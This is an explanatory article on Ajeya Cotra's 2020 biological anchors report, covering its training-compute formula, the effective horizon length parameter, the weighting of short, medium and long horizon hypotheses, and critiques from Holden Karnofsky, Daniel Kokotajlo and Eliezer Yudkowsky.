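# Neural network anchors and effective horizon length in Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report

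## What the report estimates and how its training formula works

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is a long draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. Cotra estimates how much computation a developer would need to train a "transformative" AI system with the methods of 2020, and in which year somebody could afford that much. She measures computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and writes the totals in powers of ten, so 1e16 means a one followed by sixteen zeros. Because nobody had yet built a transformative system, she uses "biological anchors" as reference points. These are quantities from nature, such as the computing power of a human brain.

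Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described this as an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She defined it by its impact to avoid arguments over whether the system would be one program or many, or whether it could have feelings. To estimate the cost, she needed something more concrete, so she imagines a single trained model that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it everywhere. She does not think it has to happen that way. A set of specialised systems might have the same effect sooner, and a shortage of data or training environments might delay it.

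Open Philanthropy wanted the forecast because its plans depended on when transformative AI would arrive. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had written in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of it arriving within 20 years. Cotra told Filan that if there was a good case for it arriving in 10 to 20 years, the foundation would put more money into AI risk and could bet on particular institutions and techniques. If she had found no plausible story for it arriving in the next 30 years, slower investments such as working with high-school students would have looked better.

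When Cotra posted the draft for comment in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she described its estimates as "very much in flux". She credits discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, but the conclusions are her own and not the foundation's.

Since the 1990s, Ray Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky and others had forecast human-level AI by estimating the brain's computing power and extrapolating the falling price of computers. They expected it to arrive once hardware that matched the brain cost $1,000 or $10,000, which put the date somewhere between 2010 and 2030. Cotra objects that these forecasts left out the computation needed to find a program for that hardware to run. In machine learning, training is how the program is found, and training a model takes vastly more computation than running it for a moment. Most of her work went into estimating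 how much computation that training would take.

The report also estimates when training would become affordable. According to Epoch AI's summary, *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for training every two to three years, that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), in Astral Codex Ten, gives the resulting forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Those growth assumptions proved too low, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

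### The six anchors

Cotra had no single best way to read a training cost off biology, so she used six and gave each a probability. Three of them skip the formula or change one of its main inputs:

- **Lifetime.** Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs while growing up, which is 1e15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 1e24 FLOP. Cotra shifts this up about a thousandfold, because machines learn less efficiently than children.
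- **Genome.** The model runs on as much computation as a brain but has only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5e8. The median is about 3e33 FLOP.
- **Evolution.** Training takes as much computation as all the nervous systems in our ancestry performed since the first neurons, about 1e41 FLOP.

She assigns about 65% of her probability to the remaining three, the neural network anchors. All three assume a model somewhat larger than a human brain, built and trained much like the networks of 2020. They use the same formula with a different value for one input.

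### The formula

Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

Here F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", a unit of experience explained below. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, which Cotra compares to the synapses of a brain. K·P^α is the number of data points the model must learn from, and H is the number of subjective seconds per data point. Multiplying the number of data points by H gives the total subjective seconds of training, and multiplying that by F gives the total training computation.

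A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. A model on fast hardware might process a thousand subjective seconds of data in one real second. Using this unit keeps hardware speed from affecting the comparison with the brain. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Cotra converts this to about 100 billion subjective seconds, or about 3,000 years of reading.

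**F, about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second.** Cotra starts from a study of the brain by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. On his central estimate, the brain has up to 1e15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP, which gives roughly 1e15 FLOP per second. Neurons might also do complicated computation internally, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so each would have to do more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to change the total much. Carlsmith's range runs from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second, and people who think the brain does a lot of hidden computation will want a higher figure.

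Cotra then multiplies this estimate by ten. A transformative model need not do everything a brain does, which lowers the estimate by perhaps a factor of ten. But human designs tend to be worse than nature's, by roughly a factor of 100 on measures such as energy use. Her example is the camera, which is bulkier than an eye and has lower resolution. The net tenfold increase is more a judgement than a measurement, and she puts a wide distribution around it.

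Cotra derives **P**, about 3e14 parameters, from F. Ordinary network designs use a fairly fixed amount of computation per parameter, between 1 and 100 FLOP, each time an input passes through the network. She estimates that a model working at human speed would make 0.1 to 10 such passes per second. For comparison, synapses fire 0.1 to 2 times a second, and people speak and read at a few words a second. Human reactions take 100 to 250 milliseconds, which would require four to ten passes a second.

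Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 1e16 FLOP per second would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. She expects developers to aim for fewer parameters because they need less data, and for simplicity she divides F by about 30. This gives a parameter count slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. The ratio of computation to parameters is not fixed in principle. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did an enormous amount of calculation with few learned parameters, while Google's GShard used only a fraction of its parameters on each pass.

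Because P is calculated from F, an error in F affects the training estimate in two ways. If the true F is ten times higher, each second of experience takes ten times as much computation, and the model also needs more data. With α at 0.8, total training computation rises about 63-fold, which Cotra rounds to two orders of magnitude.

**K·P^α** is the number of data points. It is a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier training runs that relates a model's size to the data it needs. Learning theory suggests that data should grow in proportion to parameters, which would make α equal to 1. Experiments available in 2020 gave conflicting values, and Cotra took 0.8 as her central value, so a model ten times larger needs about 6.3 times as many data points. Later work on language models suggested a value of 1. With K at 1,700, the value in her worked example, a model with 3e14 parameters needs about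 6.5e14 data points, about two per parameter.

### Effective horizon length

This leaves open what counts as a data point. In a conversation with Filan, Cotra gave some possible examples. A language model predicts a word and immediately receives feedback on the prediction. A model playing the strategy game StarCraft plays for ten minutes before it receives a win or loss signal. A student works on a hard mathematics problem for an hour before checking the answer. At the far extreme, an animal lives for years and either reproduces or does not. Each of these is one data point, but the animal's takes hundreds of millions of times as much experience as the language model's.

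The formula represents that difference with H, the effective horizon length. A training algorithm makes small changes to a model's parameters, which Cotra calls "perturbations", and keeps those that help. The report defines effective horizon length as the average amount of data a model must process to determine, with a fixed degree of confidence, whether a perturbation improved or worsened its performance on a task. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes this definition at length. H is expressed in subjective seconds by converting the amount of data into time at the human rate. Some readers have been puzzled that the definition is in terms of data while the unit is time.

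H can be long when true feedback is sparse, or when the proxies for it are noisy or biased. It can also be long when an action's consequences take a long time to play out or depend heavily on chance, or when very important situations rarely come up. So H need not equal the length of the task. Epoch AI suggests that for a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, H might be about the length of the sentence.

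Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* describes effective horizon length as the length of the feedback loops in learning a task. In its examples, someone balancing a pole on one hand finds out in under a second whether a movement helped, while someone running a company may wait months or years to find out whether a decision was good. These feedback times differ by up to eight orders of magnitude. Next-word prediction has a short horizon because the model gets feedback on every token.

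Filan wondered whether effective horizon length was just another term for noise, since machine-learning researchers already study how randomness in feedback raises the amount of data a model needs. Cotra's answer somewhat narrows the report's written definition. Suppose a model classifies images, and a coin flip decides whether it receives feedback on each guess. It now needs more images, but it can process them all at the same time because no guess depends on the one before. To make a cup of coffee, by contrast, a model must walk to the kitchen, put the pot on, wait and pour before it receives any feedback, even if that feedback is perfectly clear.

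Cotra separates noise from horizon length because she trusts extrapolation for noise but not for horizon length. She is willing to assume that the past training runs behind K and α already reflect noise, but horizons were getting longer. The Atari-playing systems of 2015 took account of roughly the next seven seconds, and she told Filan that the systems that played StarCraft and Dota, another strategy game, in 2020 looked five to ten minutes ahead. (Her report gives the Dota system only about two minutes.) A forecaster who carried the old horizons forward would therefore underestimate the training compute needed. That is a fair reason for giving horizon its own factor, but it leaves H with two meanings. The report uses a broad one that includes noise, while her argument relies mostly on a narrower one about waiting.

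Training compute is proportional to H because the formula makes the number of data points depend only on the size of the model. Suppose a model needs a trillion data points. If each lasts one subjective second, the model must run for a trillion subjective seconds. If each lasts an hour, it must run for 3,600 trillion, which takes 3,600 times as much compute because the compute per subjective second is the same. This relies on the strong assumption that a model learns no more from an hour of work followed by a single piece of feedback than from guessing one word.

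Costly training need not take a long time, because developers can run many copies of a model at once and faster than real time. Cotra told Filan that training on 100,000 data points in parallel often works well. She thought this would probably keep training practical at the shorter horizons, but was less sure about the longest.

H also differs from the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. H helps determine how much compute is needed to train a system, while METR's figure is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a finished system can complete at a given success rate.

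### A worked example: learning a new video game

Cotra works through one small example in full, estimating how much computation it would take to train a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. No model could do this by 2020, and researchers had had little success with meta-learning, which means training a model to pick up new skills efficiently by itself.

A person needs several hours of play to get good at a new game, and she sets H at one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. For size she looks to animals. Mice can learn fairly complex behaviour and their brains run at about 1e12 FLOP per second by her reckoning, so she supposes a model bigger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with F at 1e11 and P at 3e9. The sum then goes as follows:

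- Data points: 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8, or about 6.5e10.
- Experience: 6.5e10 × 3,600 seconds, or about 2.3e14 subjective seconds. That is some seven million years of play.
- Computation: 2.3e14 × 1e11, or about 2e25 FLOP.

At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a price she calls optimistic for 2020, the training run would cost about $200 million. (The draft prints 1e11 as the parameter count, which would give about 4e26 FLOP and $4 billion, but her stated result follows from 3e9.) The largest training run she knew of, for DeepMind's StarCraft system AlphaStar, had used about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. She finds it unsurprising that nobody had demonstrated a model that learns video games, since nobody was going to spend 200 times as much on one.

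If the same model could learn from one-second data points, training would cost about $65,000 under the formula. The whole difference comes from H. Cotra also uses the example to argue against her genome anchor: if meta-learning needed only as many parameters as a mouse has bytes of genome, the run would have cost under $3 million, and somebody would probably have succeeded already. The argument has some force, but it doesn't show whether the method was too expensive in 2020 or would have failed at any price.

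With the values for a transformative model, the formula gives about 6.5e30 FLOP per subjective second of horizon. At 2020 prices, even a one-second horizon would cost about $65 trillion. A one-hour horizon requires about 2e34 FLOP, and a one-year horizon about 2e38. Cotra multiplied probability distributions instead of single values, so her medians don't exactly match these figures. They run from about 1e31 to about 1e38 FLOP, depending on which of three ranges of H she assumes.

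## Short, medium and long horizons: the ranges, the arguments and the weights

Cotra calls effective horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. In 2020 she considered every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. She divides that span into three ranges, a split she describes as somewhat arbitrary, and treats each range as a separate hypothesis. Within a range she uses a log-uniform distribution, which gives every factor of ten the same probability. In the short range, for example, the horizon is as likely to be between 1 and 10 seconds as between 100 and 1,000 seconds.

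| Hypothesis | Range of H (subjective seconds) | Median H | Cotra's median training compute | Median H × 6.5e30 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 to 1,000 | about 32 seconds | 1e31 FLOP | 2e32 FLOP |
| Medium horizon | 1,000 to 1e6 | about 9 hours | 3e34 FLOP | 2e35 FLOP |
| Long horizon | 1e6 to 1e9 | about 1 year | 1e38 FLOP | 2e38 FLOP |

The bottom of the scale is close to the shortest-horizon problems that researchers worked on in 2020. The top, about 32 years, is longer than our ancestors needed to grow up and have children. (The draft prints 8.8 hours as the start of the long range. This looks like a slip, because it would put the median at about two months instead of a year. Epoch AI gives the start as 1e6 seconds.)

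The last column multiplies each median horizon by the compute that the formula requires per second of horizon. The results are about 20, 7 and 2 times Cotra's medians for the short, medium and long hypotheses, and her draft doesn't explain the gap. It matters most for the short hypothesis, whose median of 1e31 FLOP is about a twentieth of what the central values of its inputs imply. Because of the gap, H doesn't quite account for the whole spread in median compute, which rises by seven orders of magnitude from short to long while the median horizon rises by six.

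### The case for long horizons

Cotra estimates that short-horizon training, with methods much like those of 2020, could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the economically valuable work that people do. In one of her examples, a developer trains a language model on internet text, fine-tunes it on transcripts of customer service calls, lets it answer live calls, and keeps improving it with ratings from customers or supervisors. The horizon is at most the length of a call, often a few minutes. She expects it to be much shorter, because much of the training goes into learning to write sensible English, where feedback comes with every word, and because a good reply often depends only on what the customer has just said. She has similar hopes for routine programming, booking appointments, looking up papers and fiddly factory work such as tying knots.

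Making the whole economy grow ten times faster is a much harder task, and here she has an argument for long horizons:

1. A single model that has this effect on its own must learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. It might replace workers across much of the economy, and then it would have to learn on the job. Or it might speed up research so much that human scientists could not keep up well enough to teach it.
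2. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, learns far less efficiently than people do. Researchers have used it for decades without improving this dramatically, so they are unlikely to design an algorithm by hand that matches human learning.
3. Developers will therefore need meta-learning, with gradient descent serving only to find the better learner.
4. Natural selection shaped the human ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations, which on average probably lasted months or years. It may take a similar amount of experience to tell which of two similar models is the better learner.

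Cotra takes only the length of a single trial from evolution. The number of trials still comes from the scaling law, so the argument doesn't imply that training would take as much computation as evolution did.

The first step depends heavily on the words "on its own". Cotra concedes that models working alongside people might manage without this ability. For example, much of a venture capitalist's job consists of fairly separate episodes of studying a company and deciding whether to invest. A model that did this better than any human would be worth a lot even if it couldn't keep up a professional relationship for years. She sees similar episodes in law, medicine and computer security. The step is convincing for an automated scientist, but less so for an economy full of specialised tools whose weaknesses people make up for.

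For the second step she compares training times. Professional players of StarCraft and Dota practise for a few years. AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, and OpenAI's Dota system on 7,000 years of Dota. The comparison makes people look like somewhat faster learners than they are, because they already know a lot when they start playing. Cotra notes elsewhere in the report that babies may be born with some grasp of faces, objects and the structure of language. But a new network has to learn all of that from its training data, so the numbers are still a reasonable guide to how much training a developer would have to pay for.

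If the first two steps hold, some kind of meta-learning is needed, but developers may not have to train for it with long episodes. GPT-3 could already pick up some tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although it had been trained only to predict the next token. Cotra answers that a person would know how to do these tasks from the description alone and finish them in under a minute. She had seen no model learn something that takes a person several minutes to learn. Her answer was fair in 2020, but it left open whether larger models would learn harder things after the same short-horizon training.

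The fourth step is the weakest. The length of a generation determined how often natural selection could act, but developers don't have to work at that pace. An animal's number of offspring also depended on disease, food and luck, not just on how well it learned. Cotra makes a similar point about her evolution anchor, writing that fitness was often a very noisy signal and that developers could build far cleaner tests of the abilities they want. Her video-game example also weakens the case for using generation times, because she based its one-hour horizon on how long a person takes to learn a game. On that reasoning, H reaches years only if the model has to master skills that take years to learn. Some scientific skills may take that long, but then the case for a long horizon depends on what those skills are, and evolution adds little to it. Cotra calls generation time a "naive" default and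 says the true value could be much lower.

Cotra mainly pictures long-horizon training as a simulated world in which many copies of a model compete and cooperate for several subjective years at a time. Each copy would gain from being slightly cleverer than the others, which might start an arms race in general intelligence like the one she supposes our ancestors went through. OpenAI had done something similar on a very small scale, where teams of agents playing hide-and-seek came up with strategies that nobody had taught them. Alternatively, a model could spend a few subjective years, perhaps a few hours in real time, on a novel or a proof before a person judged the result. In both cases, the training would run so much faster than real time that people could take part in only a tiny fraction of it.

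### Ways to shorten the horizon

Developers would have good reason to avoid such training, and Cotra lists several ways they might do so.

One way to shorten the effective horizon is to use people's judgement as a substitute for the eventual outcome. A model can imitate what experts do from moment to moment, or people can reward actions that they expect to have good results later. Cotra points out that small children mostly want immediate approval, but adults approve of homework and tooth-brushing, which have later benefits. If judging behaviour takes a much smaller network than producing it, a modest number of human ratings can train a small model to rate the large one as often as necessary. This requires people who know which actions lead to good results, as they usually do in customer service but often don't in original research.

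Long decisions can also consist of short steps. Someone who decides to sell a company can usually explain why in a chain of simple thoughts about the offer, the company's value and its prospects. A developer could train a model on steps of that size, run many of them in sequence, and then train the model to produce the final answer directly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in roughly this way, by searching through many possible moves and then learning to imitate the results.

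Daniel Dewey makes a similar bet in *Fermi estimate of future training runs*. He supposes that a brain can complete a full cognitive step in one second, and that a model can chain such steps into long reasoning and planning. But he adds that the one-second limit doesn't restrict how long feedback may be delayed, so his bet is more about how large the model must be than about H. If a developer can judge a step only by the result of the whole chain, the horizon is still as long as the chain.

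Some skills may carry over from short tasks to long ones without special effort. Cotra expects that a large enough model trained on arithmetic with ever longer numbers would eventually learn the rules of arithmetic, and could then handle numbers far longer than any in its training. She adds that people can plan for periods longer than a generation, although natural selection never trained them over periods that long.

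It is also possible that the long-horizon part of a task is easy to learn. Her example is a simulated body with many moving parts. Learning to move it is complicated, but the feedback is almost immediate. The body earns a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 time steps, so learning which way to go has a horizon of 10,000 steps. What the model has to learn there is simple, though: keep going left. If N data points go into learning to move and M into learning the direction, the effective horizon of the whole problem is about

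(N × 1 + M × 10^4) / (N + M)

Suppose N is one million. With 10 long data points, the average horizon is about 1.1 steps, and with 100 it is about 2. With 10,000, or 1% of the total, it rises to 100 steps, and with a million it is about 5,000. The long data points account for more than half of the compute once they exceed about one in 10,000 data points.

OpenAI's Dota system may be a real example of this. A game lasts about 20 minutes, but the system learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its excellent fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. Few jobs allow this. For example, a scientist can't make up for a bad research plan with quick reflexes. Cotra is also cautious about the Dota example, because nobody really knows how to measure what share of a network's capacity goes to a particular skill, or whether it makes sense to describe a network that way.

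H can also fall if the model acts only at the start of an episode. The developer then has to simulate the consequences, but running the simulation probably takes much less compute than running the model.

Developers can combine these methods. For work whose natural horizon is hours or days, they might find that most of the skill carries over from five-minute tasks and use human feedback for the rest. Cotra expects this to take a lot of infrastructure and know-how, so she finds horizons of a few minutes more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. Her forecast leaves out this change, but she says a more accurate version would shift probability towards shorter horizons over time.

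### When a task mixes short and long horizons

A transformative model would probably have to learn some things over seconds and others over months, so H is an average over all of its training data. Cotra had heard three views on what that average might be.

On the first view, nearly all the compute goes into training a model to predict what comes next. The model learns concepts it can apply to almost anything, and a little extra training on long tasks then brings it up to human level, so H stays short. Epoch similarly argues that if developers do most of the training on short tasks and transfer the results, putting a long task's full horizon into the formula overestimates the compute.

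The second view is that a significant share of the data, perhaps 1% or 10%, must come from long episodes, especially ones that involve learning a complex skill over months or years. H is then at least that fraction of the long episodes' length. If the long episodes last a year, a 1% share makes the average nearly four days, which is in the medium range, and a 10% share makes it about five weeks, which is in the long range. Cotra leaned towards this view when she began the project.

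The third view is a compromise in which short-horizon skills help imperfectly with longer-horizon ones. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. For horizons ranging from one second to a billion seconds, Cotra finds that q = 0.2 gives an effective horizon of about 4.4 years, while q = 0.8 gives 15 minutes.

Ten horizon lengths, each ten times the one before, reproduce both of her figures if all the leftover data goes to the longest. The average is very sensitive to q because a few very long data points can account for much of it. With q at 0.8, only about one data point in two million lasts a billion seconds, but these account for more than half of the 15-minute average. Raising q to 0.9 lowers the average to about nine seconds. Nobody could measure q that precisely, so the model is more useful for showing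 how far reasonable people could disagree than for choosing a value of H.

Cotra ended up very uncertain which view was right. She writes that much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she talked to seemed to come from differing intuitions about this question.

### The weights and the median date

| Hypothesis | Weight | Total for this and all cheaper hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 5% |
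| Short horizon | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10% | 90% |
| More than any anchor | 10% | 100% |

(Epoch AI's summary has the short and long weights the other way round.)

Cotra calls the long-horizon hypothesis a "naive default" that errs on the conservative side. Besides the assumptions shared by all three neural network anchors, it assumes that meta-learning has a horizon of months or years and that developers find no shortcut around the long episodes. She gives an 80% chance that the amount of compute it implies, or less, would be enough. It might not be enough if gradient descent got stuck in bad solutions, or if the brain did far more computation than she thinks, but she sees no strong reason to expect either.

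The long-horizon hypothesis is Cotra's default but has a weight of only 15%, because the weights are probabilities for the smallest amount of compute that would work, and she thinks an amount below the long-horizon estimate probably would. The 15% is what remains of the 80% after she assigns probability to the hypotheses that require less compute.

She considers medium horizons the most likely for two reasons. Training over hours or days should allow much more valuable work than training over seconds or minutes. And if the naive horizon is several months, she finds it highly plausible that the shortcuts would reduce it by two or three orders of magnitude, which would put it in the medium range. Reaching the short range would require a reduction of five or six orders of magnitude. The second reason is weak because its starting point of several months depends on the doubtful fourth step of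 the long-horizon argument. Someone who starts from a horizon of a few hours would reach the short range after the same reduction of two or three orders of magnitude. Holden Karnofsky later argued that Cotra's treatment was too conservative.

Cotra still gave short horizons a weight of 20%, partly because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the training compute. But she reasoned that if a transformative model needed only slightly more compute than the largest training runs of the time, some company would probably have already built one, or at least something very profitable. She therefore ruled out anything below 1e23 FLOP and gave less probability to values up to 1e27. This removed about 10% of the short-horizon distribution and hardly changed the medium and long ones.

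To turn the weighted distribution into dates, Cotra combined it with her forecasts of cheaper computing, better algorithms and higher spending. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that spending on a single training run stops growing at 1% of the largest economy's output, that the price of computing levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude, and that algorithms can improve only up to a limit that depends on the hypothesis. Before those limits apply, her growth rates together make training about ten times more affordable every two and a half years. The seven orders of magnitude between the short and long medians therefore correspond to about 18 years, or more once the limits apply. She gave a 10% chance that training needs more compute than any anchor predicts, and assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century.

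*Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the report's results as about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. These were close to Cotra's overall view when she wrote the report. The median doesn't depend much on the exact weights. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast, because the anchors that require less compute and those that require more roughly cancel out. Moving most of the weight to one end would change the median, and so would different assumptions about growth. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by the organisers of a forecasting tournament on existential risk, keeps Cotra's compute distribution but uses predictions of hardware costs, spending and algorithms from superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, which moves the median to around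 2090.

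## Karnofsky's account of horizon length and his criticisms

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, summarised Cotra's report for general readers in *Forecasting transformative AI: the "biological anchors" method in a nutshell*. He concentrates on the neural network anchors because they account for most of the overall forecast. He calls the method the best available, but less trustworthy than climate modelling, which many experts have worked on for decades.

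Karnofsky also changes the forecast from when AI will make the economy grow ten times faster, which is Cotra's question, to when AI systems will be able to do essentially all the human work that advances science and technology. Cotra's argument for long horizons is most convincing for this kind of AI, but Karnofsky still concludes that her horizons are too long.

### The cost of a try

Karnofsky replaces effective horizon length with "task type". A model learns a task by trying it, or watching it done, a very large number of times. The amount of computation needed for training therefore depends on the size of the model and on how much computation each try takes. Some tasks take a person about a second of thought, such as telling whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. A logic puzzle may take several minutes. Writing a scientific paper can take months and involves dealing with the world as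 well as thinking. As in Cotra's formula, training takes more computation when each try is longer.

But many long tasks consist of short ones. In Karnofsky's example, a developer trains a model to read a partly finished essay and write a good next sentence. The model might then be able to write a whole essay one sentence at a time without ever having practised on whole essays, so its training would have required only short tries. The amount of compute needed for training therefore depends on whether the hardest and most important work, such as original research, breaks down in the same way.

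Like Dewey's chains of one-second steps, the example shortens the horizon only if a developer can judge each sentence before the rest of the essay is written. A developer training a model to imitate published essays can compare each sentence with the real one. But in an essay that tries to settle an open question, a sentence on the first page may be good only if the argument succeeds ten pages later.

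Karnofsky's scale of seconds, hours and months measures how long a person needs for a task, while Cotra's H measures how much experience a model must go through to get one useful piece of feedback. The two often go together, but they can differ. Translating a novel takes a person months, yet a model that learns from existing translations can get feedback on every sentence, so H is a few seconds. In chess, H can be longer than the time a person needs. A player can choose an opening move in a second, but a model that learns only from the final result may need an hour of play to get any feedback on a new opening.

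Karnofsky's idea of how much computation a try takes is close to what Cotra means, but his rough guide, which ranks tasks by human thinking time, can mislead. A reader who remembers only the ranking will conclude that a model must train on months-long episodes before it can do a month's work, which Cotra's definition doesn't imply.

Karnofsky says that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tries lasting days, weeks or months would cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. At Cotra's 2020 price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, that buys 1e35 FLOP, which is between her medium-horizon and long-horizon medians and much nearer the medium one. Under the central values of her formula, this much compute corresponds to tries of about four hours. Her medium-horizon median is lower than those values imply, and adjusting for that gives about a day. Karnofsky's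 figure therefore fits the short end of his range, and month-long tries would cost about 30 times as much as day-long ones.

Karnofsky expects AI developers to be able to spend $1 trillion or more on a training run eventually. Computation would then have to become a million times cheaper in effect. If hardware prices and the amount of computation needed both halve every two and a half years, roughly as Cotra assumed, this would take about 25 years, ending a few years before her median date.

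### Why he thinks the horizons are too long

According to Karnofsky, the report's technical reviewers found its treatment of task type the most contentious part. Some of them expected the most important tasks, and perhaps all tasks, to be among those that need the least computation to train. He thinks the treatment is "definitely erring in a conservative direction", meaning that it overestimates the computation needed for training and so puts the date too late. He also cites *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, an essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo whose title refers to a trillionfold (twelve orders of magnitude) increase in computation. Karnofsky draws on it for the intuitive point that the amount of computation considered in the report is truly massive, and that less could easily be enough.

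"Definitely" is a strong word for this evidence, which consists of some reviewers' opinions, an appeal to intuition and the essay example. Karnofsky doesn't show that scientific research breaks down into short tasks.

Karnofsky (2021) also makes a broader objection in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He says it is unlikely that anybody will build transformative AI by blind trial and error on long tasks. He expects narrow systems to prove useful first. Their success would attract money and researchers, and their use in business would produce data on how people work with AI, which developers could use for more training. With better designs and training methods, the systems would take on broader parts of the work until some combination of them could automate enough research to be transformative, without anybody ever carrying out one enormous training run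 on the hardest tasks. If he is right, there is no single H to estimate, because training would be spread over many systems with different horizons.

Karnofsky lists meta-learning among the things that might reduce the compute needed for training, whereas Cotra gives it as the reason training may need long episodes. Both could be right, since it might take a great deal of compute to train a model to learn, but little more for it to pick up each new skill. The forecast is about the compute needed to train the first such model, so Cotra's point matters more for it.

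Karnofsky's best guesses were similar to Cotra's, although his criticisms might suggest much earlier dates. One reason is that he doubted computation was the only obstacle. Developers also need researchers, experiments and, above all, a way to give a model a huge number of tries at the key task. That is hardest for long-horizon tasks. The internet provides an enormous number of chances to guess the next word, but nobody has a collection of a trillion research projects with a record of which decisions worked.

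His other reason is what he calls a burden of proof. He thinks claims about the arrival of transformative AI should meet a higher standard than most, so he lowers his probabilities. He would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most topics he would translate that into a probability of 60% to 65%, but here he uses 50%. This adjustment isn't based on any fact about AI, and it moves his date later, whereas his view of the horizons moves it earlier. His agreement with Cotra's dates is therefore weaker support for her value of H than it might seem.

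### Bounding, not pinpointing

Karnofsky contrasts the report with a climate model, which is meant to give a best guess by including every major influence on temperature. Cotra's framework leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, such as the supply of training data and new ways of building AI. He therefore uses it to work out which probabilities a reasonable person could defend, rather than to pinpoint a year.

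Even if training requires a model ten times the size of a brain and a huge amount of experience for each data point, the report projects that somebody could afford it by about 2060. By then developers would also have had 40 years to find a cheaper method. The long-horizon anchor therefore gives a soft upper limit, since transformative AI should arrive by about the time the most expensive plausible way of training it becomes affordable, and perhaps well before. Karnofsky writes that developers will then be "swimming in compute", and refers again to Kokotajlo's essay. On the same projections, by 2100 they could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed.

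H matters less for this argument than for a best guess, because an upper limit holds as long as the true horizon is no longer than the assumed one. But H matters a great deal for forecasts of early dates. Karnofsky says that if long-horizon tasks prove important, it is hard to imagine enough computation for them by 2036. Some AI researchers he knew thought such giant training runs were unnecessary.

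His probabilities in November 2021 were as follows.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two in three | one in three to 90% |

Cotra's own probabilities for transformative AI also vary widely with her assumptions. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her conservative estimate as 2% by 2036 and 60% by 2100, with a median of 2090, and her aggressive estimate as 45% by 2036 and 90% by 2100, with a median of 2040. Her best guess for 2100 was 80%, so Karnofsky was less confident than she was about this century, even though he thought her horizons were too long.

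Kokotajlo challenged the 2036 figure in a comment, saying he would be mildly surprised if AI had not brought the world to a point of no return by then. He argued that the world would avoid this only if several conditions all held. Every task that could bring it about would have to need a long horizon, and models would have to fail to reach human level at any of these tasks, either by generalising from shorter tasks or by splitting long ones up. Researchers would also have to fail to find a method that needed less data. And brain-sized models that, given enough data, beat people at every short task would have to do little to speed up AI research.

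Karnofsky answered that there had been several possible routes in 1970 and 1990 too, and none had led to transformative AI within 15 years. He added that GPT-3 was within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's size and had been out for more than a year, but nobody seemed to have got it to do anything much like a person doing economically relevant work. Kokotajlo replied that 15 years earlier the only route had been some unprecedented breakthrough, whereas several routes now seemed within reach. Kokotajlo's list is useful because it shows what a sceptic who relies on long horizons has to assume. These assumptions aren't independent, because if models generalise badly from short tasks to long ones, splitting long tasks into short ones may fail for the same reason.

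### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the report in an imagined dialogue with Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky quotes much of it in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Karnofsky thinks most of the attack is misdirected, because Yudkowsky treats the report as a prediction that developers will use the methods of 2020. Cotra had written that once one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody may well take that route or a cheaper one. She expected her model's probabilities to be too high for about 2025, when data and testing would hold developers back, and too low for about 2075, when developers would probably have found another path.

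One of Yudkowsky's objections does apply to the soft upper limit, which assumes that the method can produce human-level intelligence at all. He considered that assumption "not only tentative but probably false". He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far above GPT-3. He also thought that the first successful design might not have the properties that Cotra's formula multiplies together, for instance because a large part of it wasn't a neural network.

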